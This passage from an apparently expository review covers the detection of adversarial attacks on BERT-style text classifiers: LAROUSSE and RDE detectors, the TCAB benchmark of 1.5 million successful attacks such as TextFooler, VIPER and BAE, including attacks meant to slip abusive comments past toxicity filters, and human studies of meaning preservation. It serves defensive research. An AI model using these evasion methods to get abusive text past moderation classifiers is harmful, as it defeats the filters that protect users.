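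LAROUSSE estimates this average with 10,000 cuts per class. For each cut, it draws 32 training vectors and a random direction $u$, and projects the vectors onto $u$ so that each becomes a single number. It places the cut at a random point in the middle half of the range of these numbers and records what share of the 32 falls on each side. If 24 fall on the right and 8 on the left, a new text scores 0.75 for this cut if it falls on the right and 0.25 if it falls on the left. The text's depth is its mean score over all 10,000 cuts, and LAROUSSE flags the text if the depth is below a threshold.

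This procedure needs no covariance matrix, so it is unaffected by the tiny variances that ruin the plain Gaussian, and it assumes nothing about the shape of the cloud. The score also changes in steps, so an attacker can't use its gradient to find a text that evades detection. Colombo and colleagues present this as a security advantage but leave attacks on LAROUSSE to future work. The protection may be modest in practice, since attacks like TextFooler need no gradients.

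### How detection varied by attack and dataset

Colombo and colleagues fix recall at 90% and report the false positive rate, so lower figures are better. Yoo and colleagues fix the false positive rate at 10% and report recall, so readers can't compare the two sets of figures directly. Averaged over datasets and attacks with BERT as the target, LAROUSSE had a false positive rate of 32.1% and an AUC of 0.92. A Gaussian detector using the same vectors had 49.7% and 0.89, and GPT-2's likelihood score had 58.4% and 0.76. The Gaussian detector's false positive rate fell to 32.3%, almost the same as LAROUSSE's, when it used the output layer's raw class scores instead of the 768-number vectors.

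Colombo and colleagues describe their Gaussian baseline as the detector from the 2022 benchmark, but their formula uses the ordinary mean and covariance, without kernel PCA or MCD. Their baseline is therefore the plain Gaussian that RDE had already beaten. LAROUSSE can be roughly compared with RDE itself by AUC. Averaged over the same three datasets, Yoo and colleagues' results for BERT give RDE an AUC of 0.941 on TextFooler, 0.924 on PWWS and 0.916 on BAE, while LAROUSSE averages 0.933, 0.913 and 0.913. The two groups drew different samples, so these small gaps don't prove that RDE is better, but they provide no evidence that LAROUSSE improved on it.

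The differences between attacks are much larger than the differences between these two detectors. The table shows the false positive rate at 90% recall for each attack on BERT, averaged over the source datasets.

| Attack | LAROUSSE | Plain Gaussian | GPT-2 likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-adjusted | 7.9% | 27.3% | 70.3% |
| TextFooler | 18.3% | 34.9% | 48.6% |
| BAE | 22.9% | 39.3% | 73.0% |
| PWWS | 28.6% | 44.3% | 53.7% |
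| TextBugger | 32.7% | 51.3% | 46.7% |
| Kuleshov | 47.0% | 67.4% | 65.1% |
| DeepWordBug | 48.8% | 60.0% | 38.8% |
| IGA | 60.9% | 72.0% | 53.5% |
| Pruthi | 68.9% | 67.0% | 74.2% |

LAROUSSE did better on each of the four attacks in the 2022 benchmark than on any of the five added attacks, which suggests that results on the original four made detectors based on BERT's vectors look more capable than they are. To catch 90% of the simulated typing errors, LAROUSSE would have to flag more than two thirds of clean texts.

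Some of these averages are not based on comparable data. The IGA average covers only AG News and SST-2, because the attack failed on IMDB, where detection is easiest. The TF-adjusted average includes results on SST-2, which Yoo and colleagues had dropped for that attack because there were too few examples.

In Colombo and colleagues' results for BERT, word-level attacks are easier to detect on average than character-level ones, although the paper concludes the opposite. LAROUSSE's mean false positive rate is about 31% over the six word-level attacks and 50% over DeepWordBug, TextBugger and Pruthi's attack. The ranking also depends on the detector. GPT-2's likelihood score is useless against BAE but beats LAROUSSE on DeepWordBug, presumably because a misspelled word is much less probable in a sentence than a well-chosen synonym. Colombo and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of score.

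How hard an attack is to detect also depends on the target classifier. Kuleshov's attack was among the harder ones to detect on BERT, with a false positive rate of 47.0%, compared with 36.5% on RoBERTa.

Results also varied by source dataset. Averaged over attacks, LAROUSSE's false positive rate was 14.5% on IMDB, 39.8% on AG News and 42.8% on SST-2. The Gaussian detector had a higher rate on SST-2, 52.4% even with the raw class scores. Although LAROUSSE had the better overall average, the Gaussian detector with class scores had a lower rate on AG News, 23.9%.

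The results depended even on the choice of clean texts. Colombo and colleagues repeated each test with ten random samples. On IMDB, the false positive rate for Kuleshov's and Pruthi's attacks varied by more than 30 percentage points between samples, so a test on one sample is weak evidence of which of two detectors is better.

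## TCAB, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks

RDE and LAROUSSE learn what clean texts look like and flag texts that look different. A detector can also learn from examples of attacks, but it needs far more than the few hundred AG News examples that TF-adjusted produced for the 2022 benchmark. Asthana and colleagues released the Text Classification Attack Benchmark (TCAB) in October 2022, with 1,504,607 successful attacks and 909,987 clean texts. Adversarial GLUE, an earlier hand-checked benchmark, had about 5,000 attacks.

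The team wanted to find out whether an attack had altered a text and, if so, which one. *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper on the same collection, explains why identifying the attack is useful. Most attackers will probably use whatever public software is convenient, so their texts should show signs of a few known attacks. If many accounts on a social network post texts altered by the same attack, one group may be running them all. A text that matches no known attack suggests an attacker with more skill and resources.

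### Source texts and target classifiers

TCAB has six source datasets, three for sentiment analysis and three for abuse detection. AG News is not among them, so TCAB has no results on classifying news by topic.

| Source dataset | Texts | Average length | BERT's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change (tweets; negative, neutral or positive) | 62,356 | 17 words | 79.8% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 50,000 | 231 words | 87.0% |
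| SST-2 (phrases from film reviews) | 68,221 | 19 words | 91.8% |
| Wikipedia (editors' comments; 9.6% toxic) | 159,686 | 68 words | 96.5% |
| Hatebase (tweets; 83.2% toxic) | 24,783 | 14 words | 95.8% |
| Civil Comments (comments on news sites; 8% toxic) | 1,804,874 | 51 words | 95.2% |

The team chose abuse detection because people have a real motive to evade it. They fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet (a language model trained to predict the words of a text in varying orders) on each source dataset, which gave 18 target classifiers. Some of the accuracies are less impressive than they look. For example, a program that labeled every comment in Civil Comments harmless would be right 92% of the time. The IMDB classifiers use only the first 128 tokens of each review, and the average review has 231 words, so their input often omits the reviewer's conclusion.

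### Running the attacks

Xie and colleagues (2022) tried the 16 attacks then in TextAttack and the 13 in OpenAttack, a similar library. They kept the twelve that consistently fooled the classifiers without crashing, eight from TextAttack and four from OpenAttack. Both libraries include TextBugger, so the twelve attacks cover eleven methods. The team generated the attacks from November 2020 to November 2021, according to REACT-NLP's *DataSheet*, the team's documentation of the collection.

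The table shows success rates on three of the source datasets, averaged over the target classifiers. The last column gives the total number of successful attacks on all six datasets.

| Attack | Library | What it alters | IMDB | SST-2 | Civil Comments | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | TextAttack | Letters | 74% | 79% | 99% | 212,000 |
| TextBugger | OpenAttack | Letters and words | 79% | 65% | 97% | 208,000 |
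| VIPER | OpenAttack | Letters, replaced by look-alikes | 88% | 63% | 75% | 189,000 |
| PSO | TextAttack | Words | 27% | 72% | 62% | 155,000 |
| TextFooler | TextAttack | Words | 51% | 94% | 98% | 142,000 |
| HotFlip | OpenAttack | Letters and words | 36% | 42% | 75% | 129,000 |
| Pruthi | TextAttack | Letters, as in typing errors | 19% | 59% | 67% | 127,000 |
| IGA | TextAttack | Words | 0% | 59% | 64% | 126,000 |
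| Genetic | OpenAttack | Words | 46% | 34% | 80% | 94,000 |
| BAE | TextAttack | Words | 36% | 68% | 71% | 60,000 |
| TextBugger | TextAttack | Letters | 57% | 68% | 95% | 55,000 |
| FasterGenetic | TextAttack | Words | 11% | 30% | 66% | 42,000 |

As usual, the team attacked only correctly classified test texts. In the three abuse datasets, they attacked only the toxic ones, since few people want to make a harmless comment look abusive. They note one exception, an attacker who tricks someone else into posting a text that triggers the abuse filter and gets them banned.

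Each attack could submit at most 500 queries per text, which probably explains some of the failures on long texts. Jin and colleagues' TextFooler needed more than 1,000 queries for an average film review. In TCAB it succeeded on 51% of IMDB reviews, compared with 85% in Morris and colleagues' experiments. IGA, which tests a population of altered texts in every round, failed on every IMDB review and every Wikipedia comment.

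### An uneven collection

Success rates differed widely between datasets. All twelve attacks often succeeded on the same Civil Comments comment, but more than three rarely succeeded on the same IMDB review. Success rates differed much less between target classifiers, at 61% against XLNet, 63% against BERT and 66% against RoBERTa.

The number of examples from each attack depends on how many texts the team ran it on, as well as its success rate. On SST-2, TextFooler succeeded 94% of the time and yielded 5,500 examples, while Pruthi's attack succeeded 59% of the time and yielded 55,900. These figures imply about 5,900 attempts for TextFooler and 95,000 for Pruthi's attack. The uneven number of attempts also left the SST-2 part of TCAB with about 41 DeepWordBug examples for every FasterGenetic one. Across all of TCAB, Climate Change and SST-2 together supply about two thirds of the attacks, while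 Wikipedia and Hatebase together supply only about 5%.

Some of the published counts don't fit the procedure that Asthana and colleagues describe. They set aside 10% of the Climate Change tweets for testing, or about 6,200, so one attack on three classifiers could succeed at most about 18,700 times. Yet the results table lists 86,500 successes for TextFooler. The attack must have run on other tweets too, or several times on the same ones. The successes in the table total about 1.54 million, which matches the 1,539,881 that Xie and colleagues (2022) reported in January but not the 1,504,607 in the October release, so the breakdown by attack is probably slightly out of date.

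### Why all versions of a text go to the same split

TCAB can contain dozens of versions of one film review: the clean text and the results of up to twelve attacks on each of three classifiers. Putting these versions in different splits would cause data leakage, meaning the detector would get information about the test set during training.

Suppose that the examples built against BERT include one clean copy of a review and seven altered ones, which is roughly what a success rate of 63% would produce. Suppose also that a program assigns each copy to a split at random, with a 60% chance of training. For any copy in the test set, the probability that at least one of the other seven is in the training set is

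$$1 - 0.4^7 = 0.998.$$

A detector could now memorise the reviews. It would give a familiar review the label that most of its training copies had, and label an unfamiliar one clean. This rule would usually be right about the seven altered copies and wrong only about the clean one. It would also be right about reviews that had resisted every attack, since these exist only as clean texts. But it would miss every attack on reviews from outside the collection, because it would label them all clean, so its test score would not measure how well it detects attacks on new reviews.

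Leakage would probably inflate attack-labelling scores less, because recognising a review doesn't show which attack altered it. It could still raise them when two attacks by the same method on different classifiers make the same change.

Asthana and colleagues split the data 60/20/20, keeping all versions of a source text, including the clean one, in the same part. The public files contain 1,448,751 training texts and 482,914 validation texts, and the team shares the remaining 482,929 on request. Each entry records the original and altered wording, the classifier's probabilities for both, the attack, the number of queries and an identifier for the source text, which anyone making a new split can use to keep the versions together.

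This precaution doesn't remove every shortcut. In the abuse datasets, every attacked text was toxic before the attack, but the team drew the clean texts at random from the test set. If the clean Wikipedia comments are typical of their source, about 90% of them are harmless. A detector that flagged every abusive comment, without checking for tampering, would correctly pass about 90% of the clean ones and catch every attacked comment that was still abusive. Neither paper tests how much the detectors benefit from this. The benefit may be small, since detection scores on Wikipedia and Civil Comments are no higher than on the sentiment datasets. Comparing attacked comments only with toxic clean ones would show how large it is.

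Each library may also alter the text in its own way. Among the published versions of one Wikipedia comment, the two from OpenAttack have the capitals in "YOu" corrected and a space added before the next comma. None of the four from TextAttack has the added space. A detector could use such changes to recognise the software, even though they have little to do with how the attack fools the classifier.

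### Five tasks

Asthana and colleagues propose five tasks for the collection. They use the umbrella term "attack identification" for all of them.

- Attack detection is deciding whether an attack has altered a text. The detector is a function $f: \mathcal{X} \to \{-1, +1\}$ from texts to two answers.
- Attack labelling is naming the attack. The function is $f: \mathcal{X} \to S$, where $S$ is a fixed list of attacks plus "clean".
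- Attack localization is finding the altered words or letters. For a text of $N$ tokens, the output is a list $(b_1, \dots, b_N)$ in which $b_i = 1$ means that the attack changed token $i$.
- Attack target labelling is naming the classifier that the attacker was trying to fool.
- Attack characterization is inferring general properties of the attack, such as whether it changes words or letters and how much access to the classifier it needs.

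Because $S$ is a fixed list, a labeller has to label a new attack as a known one or as clean text. It has no "none of these" label for new attacks, even though such a label would point to an unusually skilled attacker.

### The baseline detector

The October paper gives results for detection and labelling. The simplest baseline is a second BERT, separate from the target classifier, fine-tuned to predict "clean" or "altered" (or the name of the attack) from the text alone.

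The stronger baselines combine this BERT's vector with three kinds of hand-made features. Text properties include text length, average word length, and counts of punctuation marks, capitals, mixed-case words and characters outside the basic English set. Language-model properties measure how natural the wording is, using RoBERTa's probability for each token and GPT-2's perplexity. Target-classifier properties include the classifier's output probabilities, the activations in each layer, and gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes.

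Texts differ in length, so the number of token probabilities or activations differs too. The team summarises each set of values by its mean, variance and quartiles, over the whole text and separately over the first quarter, middle half and last quarter. Every text thus becomes a list of numbers of the same length. A logistic regression or a set of boosted decision trees then makes the final prediction. (Boosting adds small trees one at a time, each fitted to the errors of those before it.)

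All target-classifier properties come from a RoBERTa classifier, even when the attack targeted BERT or XLNet. For those attacks, the detector measures how RoBERTa reacts to text that was built to fool another model and may not fool RoBERTa.

### Results on known attacks

Every attack in the main test also supplied training examples, so the results show how well the detector recognises familiar attacks in unfamiliar texts. Asthana and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which for detection is

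$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\text{recall} + 1 - \text{false positive rate}\big).$$

Guessing gives 50% for detection and 8.3% for labelling, which has twelve classes (the eleven methods and "clean"). The table shows results for the boosted trees using all features.

| Source dataset | Detection: BERT | Detection: RoBERTa | Detection: XLNet | Labelling: BERT | Labelling: RoBERTa | Labelling: XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
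| Climate Change | 88.4% | 91.8% | 89.8% | 67.2% | 80.4% | 80.3% |
| IMDB | 93.8% | 97.3% | 92.7% | 79.0% | 78.9% | 78.2% |
| SST-2 | 92.8% | 92.0% | 92.3% | 63.0% | 65.8% | 66.1% |
| Wikipedia | 91.4% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 49.1% | 56.7% | 55.3% |
| Hatebase | 93.6% | 93.3% | 89.3% | 63.7% | 64.0% | 62.1% |
| Civil Comments | 89.2% | 90.5% | 89.3% | 62.6% | 64.2% | 63.7% |

For attacks on RoBERTa, detection accuracy ranged from 90.5% to 97.3% and labelling accuracy from 56.7% to 80.4%. Asthana and colleagues report average detection accuracies of 91.9% for attacks on BERT, 93.2% for RoBERTa and 91.0% for XLNet, though the figures in the table average 0.2 to 0.4 points lower. Their labelling averages are 64.2%, 68.1% and 67.6%, in the same order. The slightly higher accuracy for RoBERTa is consistent with the use of RoBERTa's internal values as features.

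Training a detector on attacks seems to help a great deal on SST-2. The TCAB baseline has a balanced accuracy of 92.8%, while RDE's results for BAE, PWWS and TextFooler on BERT correspond to 69 to 78%. The size of the gap is uncertain because the two tests use different texts and different mixtures of attacks.

The hand-made features contribute less to detection than Xie and colleagues (2022) suggested in January. Their simplest baseline fed a standard BERT representation into a logistic regression and detected attacks on RoBERTa with an average accuracy of 78.6%. Boosted trees with all the hand-made features reached 90.9%. By October, fine-tuning BERT had brought the text-only detector to 90.6%, and adding every other feature raised this only to about 93%. On SST-2, the text-only detector did best for all three targets. Most of the evidence useful for detection therefore seems to be in the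 text itself. The extra features help more with labelling, where they added nearly seven points for attacks on RoBERTa.

Xie and colleagues also tried to measure how much each group of features contributes to a prediction. For feature group $A$ and class $c$ (an attack or "clean"), they averaged the size of its contribution to the logistic regression over $m$ test texts:

$$I(A,c) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\left|x_A^{(j)} \cdot w_A^{(c)}\right|.$$

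Activations and gradients came out ahead of BERT's vector on Hatebase. However, when the attacks are listed alphabetically, the published values for all 21 feature groups never fall from one attack to the next. This pattern is more likely the result of printing running totals than a coincidence, so the figures aren't a reliable basis for comparing attacks.

### Which attacks the labeller confuses

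VIPER is the easiest attack to identify. It replaces letters with similar-looking characters, many of them accented, which are rare in ordinary English text. On SST-2, the labeller from Xie and colleagues (2022) correctly identified all 5,512 VIPER examples.

FasterGenetic was among the hardest attacks to identify. On SST-2, the labeller correctly identified only 9% of FasterGenetic examples and labelled 55% as TextFooler and 31% as clean text. Both attacks replace words with others that have similar word vectors, so they can produce much the same sentence. The shortage of FasterGenetic examples probably also made the attack harder to identify. Xie and colleagues oversampled the rarer attacks, repeating existing examples until every class was the same size, but this added no new sentences to learn from.

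The labeller also confused Genetic with HotFlip about a fifth of the time, averaged over all source datasets. These attacks work quite differently, but both come from OpenAttack, so the library's formatting may partly explain the confusion.

Xie and colleagues expect labelling to be easier in practice if a moderator can combine evidence across several messages from the same account, but they don't test this.

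### Inferring properties of the attacker

The same team (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2021) had started with the broader problem of inferring from a single altered text what an attacker knows and does, in *What Models Know About Their Attackers*. For example, a company that finds signs of white-box access may suspect that someone has obtained its classifier's parameters.

They used the same eleven attack methods and every TCAB source except IMDB. For each text they computed two representations: a standard BERT sentence vector, and the mean and variance of the activations in each layer of the target classifier. A logistic regression then predicted whether the attack needed access to the classifier's internals (74% accuracy), whether it changed words or letters (75%), and whether it used linguistic constraints to keep the text natural (78%). Activations gave better results than the BERT vector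 on all three questions.

These scores may overstate what the method can infer. The study counts only HotFlip and TextBugger as white-box attacks, so a classifier that had learned to recognise those two would appear to detect white-box access. Ruling this out would have required testing the classifier on a white-box attack absent from training. The labels for the second question are also doubtful, because the study labels Pruthi's attack as word-level although it produces misspellings such as "amateirish".

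Xie and colleagues (2021) compared two methods for locating the words an attack had altered. One applied a logistic regression to BERT's vector for each word fragment and flagged a word if any of its fragments looked altered. It reached an F1 of 0.74, averaged over altered and unaltered words, compared with 0.53 for guessing. It also tended to flag neighbouring words, because BERT's vector for a word reflects its context. In "Hateful and dorky", where the attack had replaced both adjectives, it also flagged "and". It missed some look-alike letters because BERT's software can turn "îs" back into "is" before the model processes the text.

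The other method used a detector that classifies whole texts from the target classifier's activations. LIME, a tool for explaining predictions, estimated how much each word contributed to the detector's prediction of "altered". The method marked words as altered in order of importance, stopping when a score was no more than a tenth of the previous one. Its F1 was 0.63. It raised fewer false alarms than the first method but missed more altered words, presumably because a whole-text detector can identify an altered text from just one of them.

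Neither representation worked well on a new source dataset. When the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another, accuracy was 50.4 to 55.4% with activations and 54.1 to 62.8% with BERT vectors, where guessing gives 50%. Even the best BERT-based result is weak, although Xie and colleagues present these classifiers as able to generalise. Activations, which worked better on familiar texts, were barely better than guessing. A likely reason is that each target classifier is fine-tuned on its own dataset, so an activation pattern that signals an attack on a film-review classifier may not signal one on a classifier trained on tweets.

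### New classifiers and new attacks

Xie and colleagues (2022) ran two more transfer tests within each source dataset. In one, they trained detectors on attacks against two of the target classifiers and tested them on attacks against the third. Average detection accuracy was 85% with logistic regression and 87% with boosted trees. Most of the drops in accuracy were small. The largest was on IMDB with RoBERTa held out, where the boosted trees' accuracy fell from 97.2% to 82.3%. The paper doesn't say whether the same review could appear in both the training and test sets. If it could, a review attacked through BERT might be in the training set while its RoBERTa version was in the test set, and the true drops would be larger.

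In the other test, the team left out Pruthi's attack, FasterGenetic and VIPER one at a time, trained the detector on all the other attacks, and measured how well it separated the omitted attack from clean texts. All the attacks were against RoBERTa. The table gives balanced accuracy for the boosted trees. For comparison, its first column shows the ordinary test on a mixture of all the attacks.

| Source dataset | No attack held out | Pruthi held out | FasterGenetic held out | VIPER held out |
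|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Change | 88.2% | 80.7% | 84.6% | 82.9% |
| IMDB | 97.2% | 69.3% | 82.6% | 87.4% |
| SST-2 | 89.5% | 86.7% | 92.7% | 88.2% |
| Wikipedia | 93.3% | 89.0% | 91.8% | 87.9% |
| Hatebase | 93.0% | 98.3% | 98.0% | 95.2% |
| Civil Comments | 84.4% | 80.6% | 81.5% | 66.1% |

Accuracy averaged 86% for the trees and 82% for logistic regression across the held-out attacks and datasets. Xie and colleagues conclude that their detectors generalise to unseen attacks, which is fair as a statement about the average. They didn't choose easy cases, since Pruthi's attack and FasterGenetic were among the hardest to detect even when the detectors had trained on examples of them.

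However, the detectors were trained on attacks similar to these two. TextFooler and Genetic resemble FasterGenetic, and DeepWordBug also misspells words. The training data also included TextBugger, which partly resembles VIPER because it too replaces some letters with look-alikes. Detectors trained with VIPER examples caught almost all VIPER attacks. Without those examples, accuracy on Civil Comments was 66.1%. If the detector still labeled 84% of clean comments correctly, it caught only about 48% of the VIPER examples.

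Results also depended on the kind of detector in ways that would be hard to predict. On IMDB, logistic regression was 66.4% accurate on VIPER, compared with 87.4% for the trees, but it beat them on Pruthi's attack by 75.2% to 69.3%. On Hatebase, accuracy was higher on each held-out attack than on the full mixture, so the first column is not an upper limit. These attacks are probably easier than average to detect in short abusive tweets.

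Asthana and colleagues did not repeat the held-out test in their October paper or its appendices. Their fine-tuned BERT has the best published scores on TCAB, but only for attacks it was trained on. Fine-tuning could make the detector better at spotting alterations in general, or it could make it more specific to the eleven attack methods in the collection. *Robust Infidelity* (2023), a later study, uses TCAB's texts and classifiers but does not answer this question, because it is about how to measure whether explanations of a classifier's predictions are faithful.

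## Do the attacked sentences keep their original meaning?

TCAB, a collection of 1.5 million successful attacks, includes some that changed the sentence's meaning, so the classifier's new prediction was correct. The IGA attack changed "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is enthusiastic", and the predicted sentiment went from negative to positive. TCAB counts this as a success because the attack software only checks that the prediction changed and that the text met the attack's constraints. In another published example, the BAE attack made a reviewer who was "dissatisfied with the movie as a whole" satisfied with it. In a third, BAE changed "never manages" to "still manages", so the film now does what the reviewer said it failed to do.

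### How often the label survives

Asthana and colleagues paid crowd workers to measure how often attacked texts keep their original label. They drew about 30 examples for each combination of attack, target classifier and source dataset (15 for the long IMDB reviews). Five workers rated the sentiment or toxicity of each of 5,581 texts from 1 to 5, seeing only the altered version. A text counted as keeping its label if its median rating was above 3 for abusive or positive texts, below 3 for negative texts, or exactly 3 for neutral tweets.

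By this rule, 67.6% of the texts kept their original label. The rate was about 81% on each of the three abuse datasets, but only 48.3% on Climate Change, 50.7% on SST-2 and 52.4% on IMDB. The study sampled the datasets fairly evenly, but most of TCAB's attacks come from Climate Change and SST-2. Weighting each dataset's rate by its number of successful attacks gives about 57% for the whole collection.

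Abusive comments probably keep their label more often than film reviews do, because they tend to be abusive in several places. In one Wikipedia comment, BAE changed "YOu moron" to "YOu suke", and XLNet then labelled the comment non-toxic, but the next sentence still calls the reader a fool with no brains. A one-line film review may express its whole judgement in a single adjective, and most attacks replace that word first.

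The sentiment figures are hard to interpret because Asthana and colleagues give no matching figure for clean texts. Workers may have disputed some of the labels even before the attack. The rule is also strict, because a positive review counts as having lost its label if an attack made it lukewarm, with a median of 3. Workers who picked numbers at random would have preserved about 32% of the positive and negative labels, so a result near 50% is better than chance.

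*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023) provides the missing comparison with clean text. In this survey, 378 people read a mixture of clean reviews and reviews altered by nine word-level attacks on DistilBERT, all up to 50 words long. They chose the correct sentiment for 88.8% of the clean reviews and 71.9% of the altered ones. The attacks therefore account for about 17 of the 28 percentage points of error on the altered reviews.

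The rule for counting votes also matters. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) required at least four of five annotators to agree on the original label, and only about 10% of its generated examples passed. If each annotator independently picked the original label with a probability of 0.6, 68% of examples would pass with a three-vote majority, but only 34% would pass with four votes required. The stricter rule can't explain the whole gap, since *Adversarial GLUE* also included attacks on harder tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Examples that failed the vote were left out of the benchmark, which helps explain why it is so much smaller than TCAB.

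### How often the meaning survives

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested whether individual word replacements preserve meaning in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*. They ran TextFooler, PWWS, BERT-Attack and BAE against BERT on AG News and Yelp, and took 100 word replacements from each attack. Five workers saw the original and altered wording of each replacement together, in a window of 11 words, and rated from 1 to 7 whether the change preserved the meaning. A replacement counted as valid if its average rating was at least 5 ("Somewhat Agree").

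TextFooler did best, but only 24% of its replacements were rated above 5, compared with 13% for PWWS, 7% for BERT-Attack and 3% for BAE. BAE scored lowest even though its recipe has a very strict sentence-similarity threshold. A single wrong word may barely change a sentence encoder's vector, even if it reverses the sentence's meaning.

Most attacks change several words, and Hauser and colleagues call an adversarial example valid only if every change in it is valid. If $q$ is the share of valid changes and $p(i)$ is the share of examples with $i$ changed words, the probability that an example is valid is roughly

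$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} p(i)\,q^i.$$

With $q = 0.24$, a text with one change has a 24% chance of being valid. With two changes the chance is 5.8%, and with three it is 1.4%. Few adversarial examples have so few changes. When Hauser and colleagues ran TextFooler on the AG News training set, only 11% of its examples differed from the original by one or two words. Even if all of these had just one change and all the others had three, the formula would give

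$$0.11 \times 0.24 + 0.89 \times 0.24^3 \approx 3.9\%.$$

Hauser and colleagues estimate that the original meaning survives in about 4% of the examples from TextFooler, slightly fewer from PWWS, under 2% from BERT-Attack and about 1% from BAE. They conclude from this that 96 to 99% of the examples do not preserve meaning.

The estimate's weak point is its assumption that the changes in a text are independent. Hauser and colleagues argue that this makes their estimate of the share of valid texts too high, since a reader is less likely to accept a text with several changes even if each one is acceptable alone. But it could also make the estimate too low. Suppose that half the texts are easy to paraphrase, with 48% of changes valid, and the other half have no valid changes. The average is still 24%, but 5.5% of texts with three changes would be valid, four times as many as the formula predicts.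 Rating whole texts would have avoided the problem. The exact percentages are uncertain, though valid changes would have to be heavily concentrated in some texts for most of the examples to be valid.

### Why the two figures differ so much

A text can lose most of its meaning and still fit its label, because the label records only one coarse fact about it. In the Yahoo item from AG News, few readers would accept "roman" as a replacement for "new", but the altered item is still recognisably about two companies doing business together. The tests also differ. Asthana and colleagues' workers never saw the original text, so they could only judge the altered one. Hauser and colleagues' workers compared the two versions, and under the formula a whole text fails if one replacement is bad.

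In a survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants gave 71.9% of the adversarial examples the correct label but rated the preservation of meaning at only 2.11 on a scale from 1 to 4, where 2 meant "Somehow" and 3 meant "Almost".

The table compares the results by attack. The first two columns give the share of texts that kept their label, first in TCAB's SST-2 sample and then in the 378-person survey. The third gives the survey's meaning rating, and the last gives the share of single-word changes that Hauser and colleagues' workers accepted.

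| Attack | Label kept, TCAB | Label kept, survey | Meaning (1–4), survey | Word changes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 43% | 85.9% | 2.47 | 24% |
| PWWS | – | 74.8% | 2.09 | 13% |
| BERT-Attack | – | 71.1% | 2.07 | 7% |
| BAE | 31% | 55.4% | 1.70 | 3% |
| IGA | 62% | 87.5% | 2.58 | – |
| FasterGenetic | 48% | 84.2% | 2.67 | – |

BAE ranks last wherever the studies cover the same attacks, but the studies agree much less on the actual rates. In the survey, TextFooler's texts kept their original label about as often as clean texts did, and twice as often as in TCAB. Part of the gap is probably due to the survey forcing a choice between positive and negative, while TCAB counted a neutral rating as a lost label.

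### What it costs to write better sentences

The 2022 benchmark's TF-adjusted attack came out of an attempt to fix this problem. Morris and colleagues had asked workers to rate, from 1 to 5, whether they agreed that TextFooler's changes preserved the meaning of film and restaurant reviews. The average rating was 3.28, between 3 ("Not sure") and 4 ("Agree"). They warn that the wording of the question matters, because people tend to call two sentences "similar" when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ.

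They then used human ratings to set the attack's thresholds. One group of workers judged pairs of words, and their ratings were used to set the minimum word similarity at 0.9. Another group judged sentences produced at five levels of sentence similarity, and on average agreed that the meaning was preserved at 0.98. On short film reviews, the new thresholds and a grammar checker raised the average rating from 3.37 to 4.18 but cut the attack's success rate from 86.6% to 10.6%.

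The word threshold caused most of the drop in the attack's success rate. Without it, the attack succeeded on 52.9% of the reviews, compared with 28.7% without the sentence threshold and 11.6% without the grammar checker. TF-adjusted also yields a much smaller dataset. From the same 9,595 training reviews, it produced 825 adversarial examples, while TextFooler produced 7,382.

Hauser and colleagues thought these thresholds too strict, because workers had accepted some changes with lower similarity scores. But when they corrected TextFooler to compare each altered version with the original text instead of the previous altered version, its success rate on AG News fell from 85.0% to 25.0%, even at its original thresholds. With thresholds of 0.8 for word similarity and 0.90 for sentence similarity, it fell to 7.5%. BERT seems to withstand most synonym swaps that a careful reader would accept.

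### Audits from 2025 and 2026

Newer attacks still often change the meaning of the text. *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (Fazla, Krauter and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that tries several lines of word replacements in parallel and can also delete words. On a fact-checking dataset, it fooled an adversarially trained RoBERTa every time, with an average automatic similarity score of 0.84 out of 1. Human judges in a shared competition examined a sample, nearly all of it from that dataset and classifier, and found that 7% of the texts preserved the original meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. Fazla and colleagues suspect that the language model supplying the replacements sometimes chose antonyms, and that the deletions broke the grammar.

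A genetic attack in *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) changes nearly twice as many words as two older attacks, one of them BAE, but lowers the classifier's accuracy more. The paper recommends it for stress tests in which staying close to the original text matters less. That is a reasonable use, but the attack would be a poor source of examples for a detector meant to catch subtle changes.

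Some recent studies use a language model as the judge. In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o the output of five attacks on BERT that use only the predicted label, not the probabilities. On AG News, GPT-4o assigned the original topic to 73.2–87.4% of the adversarial examples, depending on the attack, compared with 89.4% of the clean texts. It "fully understood" only 9.7–15.5% of the adversarial examples. The paper doesn't report the equivalent figure for the clean texts, which are short, clipped descriptions that can be hard to follow even before an attack.

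Ten volunteers also labelled altered film reviews. On short reviews, the volunteers identified the original sentiment for 62.8 to 70.4% of the texts, while GPT-4o identified it for 60.6 to 66.2%. The comparison is rough because the attacks had a larger query budget in the human test, but it gives no sign that GPT-4o judged labels much worse than people did.

Such judges may be unreliable, though. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared language-model judges with human labels of whether an attack had drawn harmful output from a model, and found the judges only slightly better than chance on average. Judging harm differs from recognising a news topic, but in both cases an attack has produced text unlike what the judge usually handles. Small human studies also have limits. *Q-FAKER* (2025) used a ChatGPT ranking and four human raters to conclude that its attack preserved meaning well. Dyrmishi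 and colleagues found that most earlier evaluations by the inventors of attacks had also used only a handful of people.

### What invalid examples do to a detector

A detector's training label indicates whether software altered the text, so the label is correct even when the meaning has changed. However, careless attacks leave clues that a careful attacker would avoid.

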